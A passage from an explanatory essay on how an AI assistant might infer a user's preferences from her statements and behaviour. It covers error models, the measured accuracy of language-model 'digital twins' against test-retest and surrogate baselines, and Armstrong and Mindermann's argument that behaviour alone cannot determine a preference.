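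Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) describe a successor called PROSE, which learns from texts that users wrote on their own. They criticise earlier systems that learn from a user's edits to a draft. Users correct only the drafts they find inadequate, so those systems cannot learn the difference between good and excellent, and the draft itself influences what the user ends up writing.

PREDICT's check against other examples is also an error model. It treats a component that fits only one example as an accident, and one that fits most of them as a preference. This would remove a stray exclamation mark but keep a bad habit like the smoker's, which would get the top score because it is consistent.

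*EpiPersona* (2026) uses a different safeguard, which lets a language model leave a choice unexplained. It gives the model a conversation, the reply the user chose and the reply the user rejected, and asks for the lasting preference that best explains the choice. It tells the model to return an empty string if it cannot reasonably infer one. The noisy-choice formula, by contrast, always shifts some probability unless every candidate explains the choice equally well.

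### One formula for words and deeds

Jeon and colleagues combine Mara's statements with her actions by treating both as choices. Their method requires a designer to specify the options the person had and what each would mean for the machine's behaviour. With a robot's off switch, the options are to press the button, which stops the robot, or to leave it alone, which lets the robot carry on. Pressing the button is therefore evidence that the person would rather the robot stop than do whatever it was about to do.

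A person chooses each sentence over others they could have used. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said that instead, so the instruction is evidence that they want it to go somewhere.

Once every statement and action is a choice c_i, a single likelihood covers them all:

P(c_1, …, c_n | R) = P(c_1 | R) × … × P(c_n | R).

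Each factor uses the noisy-choice formula with its own β_i, so a designer can treat Mara's remarks to friends as less reliable than her payments. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the observations are independent once the preference is known.

The inference can fail if the designer is wrong about which options a person has. Steinhardt and Evans warn that if a system assumes someone has an option they lack, it may infer that they strongly dislike it. For example, if Mara can't drive but the system assumes she can, it would treat her bus journeys as evidence that she dislikes driving.

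Statements can also help interpret the actions they accompany. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who books an expensive JetBlue flight. The booking alone suggests that the traveller may like JetBlue, expensive flights or both. If the traveller asked for "the JetBlue flight", they probably chose it for the airline and may still prefer to pay less. The paper's model assumes that people choose words both to identify the flight they want now and to describe their general preferences. In a game where one person knew the preferences and another had to book flights, the model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than versions that treated words only as identifying a flight.

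*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies the same idea to an assistant that follows a person's ambiguous instructions while watching what they do. In two simulated environments, the assistant's inferences closely matched those of human raters, and it did better than a system that relied on actions alone.

The formula needs the probability of each sentence given each possible preference, and no table of these probabilities exists. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gets them from a language model. The method instructs the model to play a person with a particular goal, then calculates how likely the model would be to produce the user's words. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more likely from a person who wants cocoa than from one who wants noodles. The method also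 includes a person with no stated goal. If "I'd like something refreshing" fits that person best, the system treats its list of goals as incomplete and adds new ones. The error model for speech is therefore what the language model has learned about how people talk.

### Should the assistant renew the membership?

Suppose Mara did sign the gym contract, and it is now up for renewal. The assistant has no idea whether she wants to renew, so it starts at 50%. It asks her, and she says yes. She would say so with probability 0.9 if she wanted the membership, but she tends to be enthusiastic about gyms, so she would also say so with probability 0.6 if she did not. Of her last four planned sessions, she skipped three and attended one. The assistant assumes that she skips a session with probability 0.4 if she wants the membership and 0.8 if she does not. The two hypotheses then score

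wants it: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.01728

does not: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.03072

and the probability that she wants the membership is 0.01728 / (0.01728 + 0.03072) = 0.36. An assistant that acts on the likelier hypothesis cancels.

But people who want to go to the gym often give in to the temptation to stay home. Suppose the assistant allows for this by assuming a 0.7 chance, rather than 0.4, that Mara skips a session she wants to attend. The table shows how many times more likely each observation is if she wants the membership than if she does not.

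| Observation | No temptation | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 |
| Each skipped session | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 |
| The attended session | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 |
| All five together | 0.56 | 1.51 |
| Probability that she wants it | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The assistant now renews, although Mara has said and done the same things. The only difference is an assumption about how often people skip sessions they want to attend.

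More of the same evidence would widen the disagreement. If Mara skipped twelve sessions out of sixteen, the probability that she wants the membership would be 0.03 under the first error model and 0.60 under the second. Under the second model, skipping three sessions in four is almost equally likely whether or not she wants the membership, so the 0.60 comes almost entirely from her saying yes.

Other assumptions matter as much. In the noisy-choice formula, the temptation works like a fixed bonus for staying at home. If that bonus also applied when Mara did not want the membership, her chance of skipping in that case would rise from 0.8 to 0.93, and the probability that she wants the membership would be 0.74. If she skipped all three sessions because of one deadline at work, they would be closer to one observation than three, and counting them as one gives a probability of 0.69 even without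 any temptation.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar comparison on a simulated procrastinator named Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. One model assumed that Alice chose well apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she wrote it, the model's estimate of how much she cared rose only to about where it had started. The other model allowed for temptation, in the form of hyperbolic discounting, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

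### Where an error model comes from

Assumptions about how people's actions depart from their preferences usually come from common sense. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the path of someone whose two earlier trips suggested a preference for a vegetarian café. This time, the person set out for the café but stopped at a doughnut shop on the way. The most popular explanation was that the person gave in to temptation. When the path instead took a detour around the doughnut shop, the most popular explanation was that the person was avoiding temptation. People make these inferences easily because they understand one another's lapses, but it is harder to write down every kind of lapse for a machine. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who keeps forgetting passwords. A system with no model of forgetting might infer that the person wants to reset them.

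Schwarzer and colleagues propose learning how behaviour relates to reward from data. They collect behaviour from tasks where the true reward is known, then train a model to predict the reward from it. If people behave the same way in training and in use, then with enough data the method makes the best inference the behaviour allows, even when the behaviour is clumsy. This works for a robot arm moving objects because the experimenter sets the goal. For Mara's gym membership, someone would first need data from people whose true wishes about gyms were known. Finding out those wishes is the original problem, which behaviour alone cannot solve.

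How accurate the error model has to be depends on the setting. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies mild conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Improving the model would then reliably improve the inference. The paper also reports that without such conditions, even tiny errors in the model can lead to enormous errors in the reward. A small error can still change a decision, as it did when Mara's probability moved by only 0.24 but crossed the line between cancelling and renewing.

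### What a copy cannot correct

Behavioural cloning copies a person's actions without inferring her preferences. If Mara has always let her memberships renew because she forgot the deadline, an accurate copy of her will let this one renew too. More data and a better model only make the copy reproduce that mistake more faithfully. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads to human mimicry "and no farther".

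A program that imitates a person can avoid some of her mistakes. If Mara picks the better meeting slot nine times in ten, a program that always takes her most probable action will pick it every time. But a designer who chooses that rule over reproducing her choices in their usual proportions is already assuming an error model in which her slips are rare and random. The rule would not help with the gym, where her most probable action is to stay at home.

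Preference inference can do better than the person because the error model specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He also notes that the usual test of a model, how well it predicts behaviour, doesn't show which parts are mistakes. Imitation needs no error model, but it cannot correct Mara's mistakes. Inference can correct them only as well as its error model distinguishes them from her preferences. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she avoids the gym because she is giving in to temptation, it will keep paying for the gym even though she was right to stay away.

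## How accurately a person's answers can be predicted

Whether an assistant imitates Mara or infers her preferences, its developers can only test it against something she says or does. They usually hide some of a person's survey answers from a language model, give it the rest, and check how closely its predictions match the hidden answers. Researchers have done this with thousands of people. In some studies, the model matches people's answers nearly as often as people repeat their own answers two weeks later. In others, giving the model 500 of a person's answers helps it predict the hidden ones little more than giving it their age, income and politics. Part of the difference comes from how researchers calculate accuracy.

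### How to read an accuracy figure

A digital twin's accuracy means little until we know how often the most common answer to each question would have been right. Suppose Mara answers 100 survey questions and her digital twin matches 73 of her answers. A program with no information about her might do almost as well by always giving the most common answer. For example, if nine people in ten agree that children should learn to swim, answering "agree" for everyone is right 90% of the time.

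Another useful comparison is a twin built from demographics alone, such as age, sex, education and party. If a twin with Mara's full record is no more accurate, her two years of messages have not improved the predictions, and the model is answering as it would for anyone of her age and background.

Test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again later, is a benchmark for how much predictions of their answers could improve. If Mara repeats only 80 of her 100 answers after two weeks, nobody should expect a model to predict all 100. But a model's accuracy can exceed test-retest agreement. Suppose Mara would agree with a statement on four days out of five. Her answers on two different days match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always predicts she will agree is right 80% of the time.

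Studies also differ in what they count as accurate. Some require the twin to pick exactly the same option. Others give partial credit, using the formula

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If Mara answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Partial credit makes every score look higher. If people's answers were spread evenly over the seven options, a program that answered 4 for everyone would score 0.71.

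### Why accuracy can be high when correlation is low

A program that answers 4 for everyone does not predict how people's answers differ. To test whether twins do, researchers calculate the correlation between people's answers to a single question and their twins' answers. The correlation is close to 1 if people who give high answers have twins that give high answers, and close to 0 if the two sets of answers are unrelated.

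*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two people who have similar demographics and rate how little control they feel they have on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | First person | Second person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 2 | 4 | |
| Twins given only demographics | 3 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Twins given the full record | 3 | 5 | 0.83 |

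Every prediction is wrong by one point, so both kinds of twin are equally accurate. But only the twins with the full record correctly predict that the second person feels less in control. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues asked real participants about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The correlation matters to Mara even if her assistant serves only her and never has to rank her against other people. It shows whether a twin's answers depend on the person or would be much the same for anyone.

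### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulated twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer their life story and their views on subjects such as policing. The interviewer followed a sociologists' script and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played several games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

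In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They put a participant's interview, survey answers or both into the prompt, always leaving out the question the twin had to answer. They also dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled something the interviewer had asked. A twin's answer counted as accurate only if it was the exact option the participant had chosen.

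The table shows each method's accuracy in three ways. The second column of figures is that accuracy divided by the test-retest agreement. The third is the method's improvement over always guessing the most common answer, divided by the improvement needed to match test-retest agreement.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
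| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

On these questions, knowing a person's demographics improved predictions by only about one percentage point over knowing nothing about the person. Using the interview and survey together improved them by 13.5 points, which is a large gain given that people themselves would score only 20.2 points above guessing the most common answer. The fine-tuned model did better still, but it had trained on participants' answers from the same study, and an assistant that sees a question for the first time has had no such training.

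Park and colleagues found that an interview transcript directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The twins' accuracy seems to have come more from facts like this than from the way people talked, since twins given only a bullet-point summary of the interview scored 68.7%, almost as high as with the full transcript. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

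### Where the 85% comes from

In the first version of the study by Park and colleagues, digital twins using an older model, GPT-4o, matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The best-known figure from this research, that digital twins are 85% accurate, is the first percentage divided by the second.

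Dividing by test-retest agreement reasonably allows for people's inconsistency, but it makes weak predictions look strong. In the revised results, a program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this scale. Readers who assume 85% is measured from a baseline of zero will greatly overestimate how much the interview contributed. Park and colleagues also reported a fairer comparison, in which twins given only demographics scored 0.71 in the first version.

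### Games played for money

The games were the part of the study in which answers had consequences. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Park and colleagues converted all choices to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far off the predictions were. Random guesses were off by 0.39 on average, and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The twins were off by between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information they had. In a game about dividing $10, a twin based on a two-hour interview would be off by about $2.80, about the same as always guessing the average.

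When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21, so randomness in people's choices does not explain the mismatch between the players and their digital twins. Giving the twins more information did not bring them closer to individual players. The choices of twins given interviews or surveys correlated with the players' choices at 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.56 for twins given only demographics.

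Park and colleagues trace the problem to *hyper-rationality*, the twins' tendency to choose whatever would earn the most money. They also suggest that interviews may reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Studies of exercise have found a similar gap between intentions and actions. Mara's assistant may have the same problem, because its job is to spend her money rather than fill in surveys for her.

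Several members of the team have a financial interest in the technology. Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. They have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot rebuild the twins.

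### The same people, new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from Columbia University, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and views. Participants took almost two and a half hours on average to complete all four rounds. Each person's digital twin, a language model given their answers, then predicted that person's answers in 16 classic experiments on judgement and a shopping task with 40 products.

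The twins were 71.72% accurate, compared with 59.17% for random guessing and 81.72% for people repeating the tasks two weeks later. Random guessing scored so well because the measure combines exact matches on yes-or-no questions with partial credit on scales. The twins closed about 56% of the gap between random guessing and test-retest agreement. Using random guessing as the baseline makes this result look better, because it is easier to beat than always giving the most common answer.

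The errors were systematic. In one scenario, a flu kills 10% of those it affects, and a vaccine against it kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. An assistant with this fault would accept the vaccine on behalf of nearly everyone who would have refused it. Another task was to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a suggested high or low number. The suggested number biased people's estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

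Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies of their own, putting entirely new questions to a total of 1,784 of the original participants. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and how they felt about companies using algorithms in hiring. Accuracy here includes partial credit for predictions that were not exactly right.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
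|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Answers to 14 demographic questions | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. The full record improved the correlation, so it gave the twins some information about individuals. But at a correlation of 0.197, a twin's answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

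The twins' answers were mostly too close to the generic answer the model would give for anyone. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from the generic answer by 17.5% of the scale, and from the answer of the person it represented by 25.2%. Correlations were higher for questions about personality or technology and lower for politics. They were also lower for questions where one answer would make a better impression, and the twins appeared to favour that answer more than people did.

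### Why the studies disagree

Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues scored answers differently, so their similar results (72.8% and 0.748, respectively) don't mean that the twins performed about equally well. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, and random guessing would have been right only 27% of the time in the first version of their study. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit, and random guessing scored 63%.

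The correlations are also hard to compare. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues originally calculated theirs across questions, separately for each participant. Some statements get stronger agreement than others from nearly everyone, so a twin that gives typical answers will correlate well with almost anyone. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated correlations both across questions and across people on the Twin-2K-500 data. Those across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30. For about half the tasks, the correlations across people were no higher than random answers might produce.

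The studies also asked different questions. Park and colleagues gave some of their twins a participant's answers to most of the General Social Survey and asked them to predict the rest. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the original 500 questions had not covered. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used the same measures as Peng and colleagues, but took all its questions from an existing German household survey that covers subjects such as work, family and consumption. Its best correlation across people was 0.590, three times as high as Peng and colleagues'. Familiar questions probably explain part of the difference. But household surveys also ask about many facts, and it may be easier to predict from a person's other answers whether they own a car than whether they would share an article.

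The choice of model seems to matter less, although nobody has tested this fully. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as well as GPT-4.1, and none of their variations produced a correlation above 0.232. Zhang and Ma tried six models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, and accuracy ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0%. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 changed the accuracy of twins built from interviews by less than a point, though the survey questions were not quite the same.

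The newer twins clearly did better on one test. Park and colleagues checked whether a twin's answers more often matched those of the person it represented or those of a generic model given no information about that person. Twins given only demographics matched the generic model 75% of the time and the person 61%. Twins given the interview and survey matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%. This reverses what Peng and colleagues found, but the record, the questions and the model all differed between the two studies, so the result does not show which of them made the difference. The two sets of results would be easier to reconcile if someone asked Park and colleagues' interviewees the new Columbia questions.

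### Replacing some of the people in a study

Companies and researchers would like to use digital twins to survey fewer people. Even inaccurate twins could help. If they are always too optimistic by the same amount, for example, researchers can question a few real people, measure the error and subtract it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this would work.

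What matters is whether the twins can tell which people will answer above or below the average. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average for each experimental condition from people's answers, did the same for the twins, and correlated what was left. If that correlation is ρ, then even an unlimited supply of twins can remove at most a share ρ² of the variance in the researchers' estimate. Suppose researchers planned to question 1,000 people but found only 900. The twins can make up for the missing 10% only if

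ρ² > 1 − 900/1,000 = 0.1,

which means a correlation above about 0.316.

In 12 comparisons built from the published Twin-2K-500 answers, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, which would at best reduce the number of people needed from 1,000 to about 933. Wang and colleagues simulated the shortage of people 500 times for each comparison, using the original sample sizes, and the twins never made up for it.

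Yet some of the same twins reproduced average results well. In one experiment, people were more willing to gamble when a choice was described in terms of losses rather than gains. The effect was 0.761 standard deviations in people and 0.941 in their twins, but the correlation between individuals and their twins was only 0.003. The model had evidently learned how people in general respond to the wording, but it could not identify who would respond more strongly. An assistant built the same way could correctly predict how people respond on average and still be unable to tell whether Mara is an exception.

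Wang and colleagues also tested the twins on how Democrats and Republicans see each other. These answers should have been easier to predict, because the model's input included each person's party, which clearly bears on them. The best of six models still reached an average correlation of only 0.222.

### How well relatives do

Relatives have to make similar predictions when a patient is too ill to choose a treatment and has not recorded their wishes in an advance directive. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of such predictions. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the person who would decide for them guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and decision-makers, the guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the decision-maker,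 or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

Tossing a coin would correctly predict half of patients' choices to accept or refuse a treatment. Always predicting the most common choice is a harder baseline to beat. Smucker, Houts and colleagues reported in 2000 that this method predicted elderly patients' wishes about life-sustaining treatment as accurately as the patients' chosen surrogates did. Even a spouse of forty years who knows a patient well may not know whether they would want a ventilator.

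This finding led researchers to propose *patient preference predictors*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar patients choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts. They argued that this was feasible and desirable, but did not measure how accurately such a model would predict patients' choices.

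Personal writing alone may not be enough to predict a person's answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked four models to complete a personality questionnaire as particular people, using those people's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and neither did longer excerpts. The models did best on people with average personalities, and often gave middling answers for people with very high or very low scores. Newer models might learn more from the posts, but a person's posts may contain little about their personality, and perhaps even less about whether they would want to be put on a ventilator.

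The 68% accuracy for relatives cannot be compared directly with the 72.8% for digital twins, because the questions and the number of options differed. The relatives' result does show that people who know someone well can still fail to predict their choices. A hospital has a reason to use a predictor only if it is more accurate than both relatives and always guessing the most common answer.

### Conditions for success

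The best-supported finding is that a rich record helps. Park and colleagues gained 12.4 percentage points by replacing demographics with interviews and surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave their twins more information in stages, and accuracy and correlation kept rising, though by less once the twins had the most informative three-quarters of the questions. Twins given a person's raw answers were also more accurate than twins given a written summary of the person. This suggests that an assistant should keep Mara's actual messages as well as its conclusions about her.

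The record also has to be relevant to the question. Zhang and Ma tested this by varying what they told twins before asking about personality. The most relevant part of the record worked almost as well as the whole record, while demographics alone did worse. The low correlations that Peng and colleagues found suggest that predictions get much worse on unfamiliar topics, but no study has varied only the familiarity of the questions.

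Predictions are plausibly better for stable preferences, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that changes from one week to the next. Park and colleagues found that their participants tended to be least consistent after two weeks on the survey questions that Americans answer least reliably over several years. But they tested their twins against answers given in the same round as the interview, so their results cannot show how well a twin would do with a record as old as Mara's, or whether it would detect that some of her recorded preferences were out of date.

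Quick feedback may also help, but this is largely untested, because these studies scored the twins' answers without letting the person correct them. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used real people's answers to correct the models' estimates of how Democrats and Republicans see each other. With 500 answers, GPT-5.4's average error fell from about 26 points to under 4. The correction made the average estimate more accurate but did not help the model tell individuals apart, so an assistant would still need Mara's own corrections to learn where she differs from other people.

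Moving her weekly meeting meets all of these conditions. Her record contains many similar moves, her work habits have changed little, and if the assistant picks a bad time, she will notice and move the meeting again. The assistant can also test itself without inconveniencing her. It can predict which slot she will choose and compare its accuracy with that of a program that always suggests Thursday at ten.

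## Why behaviour does not determine a preference

An assistant could predict everything Mara says and does and still not know what she wants. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she pursues it, including her false beliefs, habits and lapses. The assistant can observe only the behaviour, and many combinations of a preference and a way of pursuing it would produce the same behaviour, just as 3 + 7 and 6 + 4 both make 10.

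People sometimes choose what they do not prefer, as when someone puts salt in her tea by mistake. The revealed-preference tradition in effect denies this by assuming that people choose what they prefer, which implies that she prefers her tea salty. Researchers interpret other evidence, such as brain scans, by matching it against what people say and choose, so it also depends on behaviour. The argument depends most heavily on the claim that many combinations fit the same behaviour, and that claim has been proved.

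*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) concludes that agreement between a language model's choices and people's does not by itself show that the same mechanism produced both. A digital twin that matched all of Mara's answers might still arrive at them differently than she does.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use two functions to describe a person. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person's policy π is p(R). The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias, so it is the most general form of error model. A perfectly rational planner would return the best policy for R, while a forgetful person's planner would return one that misses renewal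 dates.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by supposing that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π and how the world responds to each action, so watching the person any longer would add nothing. The observer only has to *decompose* the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

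The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. This planner produces π for any R, so behaviour does not rule out any reward function. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

Bayes' rule does not get round this. To calculate how likely a person's behaviour is if she wants R, an observer has to average over the planners she might have:

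P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The term P(p) is the plausibility of each planner before any observation, and no amount of behaviour can supply it.

Researchers already knew of other ways behaviour leaves rewards uncertain. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choices, but this is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. A choice between options that share a feature, like Jeon and colleagues' two robot paths to the same goal, doesn't show how much the person values that feature, but an experimenter can solve this by offering different options. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains however many situations the observer sees, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows how the person would behave in all of them.

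### Tea, coffee and salt

Suppose Mara always takes tea with sugar when the office kitchen has both tea and coffee. One morning a colleague swaps the sugar and salt jars, and she puts salt in her tea. Her complete policy includes this mistake, since she would make it whenever someone swapped the jars without telling her. The ordinary explanation is that sweet tea has a reward of 1, coffee 0 and salted tea −1, and that she picks the option she thinks is best but is wrong about what is in the jar. Call this explanation (p, R), where p is how she chooses and R is her reward. Four other pairs produce the same behaviour.

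| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Sweet tea, then coffee, then salted tea | Picks the best, with a false belief about the jar |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows her policy regardless |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do whatever she in fact does | Picks the best |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To do anything else | Picks the worst |
| (−p, −R) | Salted tea, then coffee, then sweet tea | Picks the worst, with a false belief about the jar |

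Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs *degenerate*. The pair (p_π, 0) combines the planner from the proof with a reward of zero for every action. R_π gives a reward of 1 to the action Mara takes in each situation and 0 to all the others, and the greedy planner p_g picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Under (p_g, R_π), Mara wanted salt in her tea on exactly the mornings when someone had swapped the jars, so adding it was not a mistake. The pair (−p_g, −R_π) negates both the planner and the reward, which makes everything she does a mistake. None of the three pairs distinguishes adding the salt from making the tea, so none would help an assistant decide which of her habits to correct.

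The last pair does separate them, but the wrong way round. The planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so applying it to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R. On this explanation, Mara prefers coffee to sweet tea, reliably picks what she likes least, and got her favourite drink, salted tea, only by accident on the morning the jars were swapped. An assistant that accepted this explanation would predict her choices perfectly but would bring her salted tea.

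In theory, asking her would not settle the matter, because how she would answer is part of her policy. If she says she prefers tea, that is also consistent with the perverse planner, under which she wants the assistant to believe she prefers coffee and picks the worst sentence for that purpose.

Suppose the assistant knows nothing about her rewards and has to order either tea or coffee. Its *regret* is the reward it could have achieved minus the reward it did achieve. If her reward is 1 for tea and −1 for coffee, ordering coffee has a regret of 2, the largest possible. Ordering tea has the same regret if her tastes are the other way round. If the assistant orders tea with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) if she prefers tea and 2q if she prefers coffee. One of these is always at least 1, so the best it can do in the worst case is toss a coin, which guarantees an expected regret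 of at most 1, half the maximum.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to human behaviour. For any policy π that the assistant follows,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the left side takes the worst reward function R for that policy, and the right side takes the worst combination of any policy π′ and any R. Since Mara's behaviour rules out no reward function, it does not rule out the one on the left. This is a bound on the worst case and does not show that an assistant is likely to do so badly. It shows that behaviour alone cannot guarantee anything better.

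### Why preferring the simpler explanation does not help

Few people would take most of these explanations seriously. Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they use *Occam's razor*, the rule of preferring the simplest one. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why that rule fails here.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Take a program that outputs any compatible pair. A few more instructions, which apply the planner to the reward function, turn it into a program for Mara's policy. A few more turn the policy into a degenerate pair, since "ignore the reward and follow π" is a short thing to add once π is available. If all these conversions add at most c bits, then for every compatible pair (p, R),

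K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. If the shortest program for any compatible pair were a million bits long and c were 200, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,200. Reversing the signs of both parts is another short conversion, so K(−p, −R) is also within c of K(p, R).

Explanations whose lengths are "within c" of each other can still differ greatly in probability. In the usual version of this rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If reversing the signs took ten bits, the ordinary explanation of Mara's tea might be a thousand times more likely than the reversed one. But which version needs the extra bits depends on how someone writes the program. Engineers routinely describe the same problem as either maximising a reward or minimising a cost. A program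 might list a number for each drink and pick the lowest, and its length would not show whether the numbers measure how much Mara wants each drink or how much she wants to avoid it.

The argument from simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the correct explanation of Mara and every other explanation takes a billion digits. Applying Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small but leave how small to intuition, which is why they describe their claims about simplicity as "semi-formal". Theorem 1 does not involve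 simplicity and holds in any language.

The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but the correct pair could be too, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that it is more complex. It would have to include exactly how far each choice falls short of being rational. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would need the size of that effect for every product and every person. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and a person's own judgements sometimes change after someone has argued with them. Including these judgements in the pair would add information that the policy does not contain.

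These arguments are qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer the conclusion as a conjecture. It has a gap, because even a very complex explanation can be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If Mara's brain contained something like a ranking of drinks and a separate procedure for getting the best one, the shortest program for her behaviour might well include both. Christiano gives a reason to doubt that brains are so tidy, describing human decisions as the product of a mess of interacting processes that evolution optimised for reproduction. But the conjecture is still less secure than the rest of the argument, and the reversed pair remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

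Other definitions of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but other degenerate pairs split the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

The observer needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or how rationally they pursue it that cannot come from observation. One example is "People rarely choose what they like least". Steinhardt and Evans mention another, that a decision tends to be closer to someone's true values when they have spent longer on it, consulted experts or tried out the options first. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about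 what is. In their comparison, the reward function is the "ought" and the behaviour is the "is".

### The "easy" version of the problem

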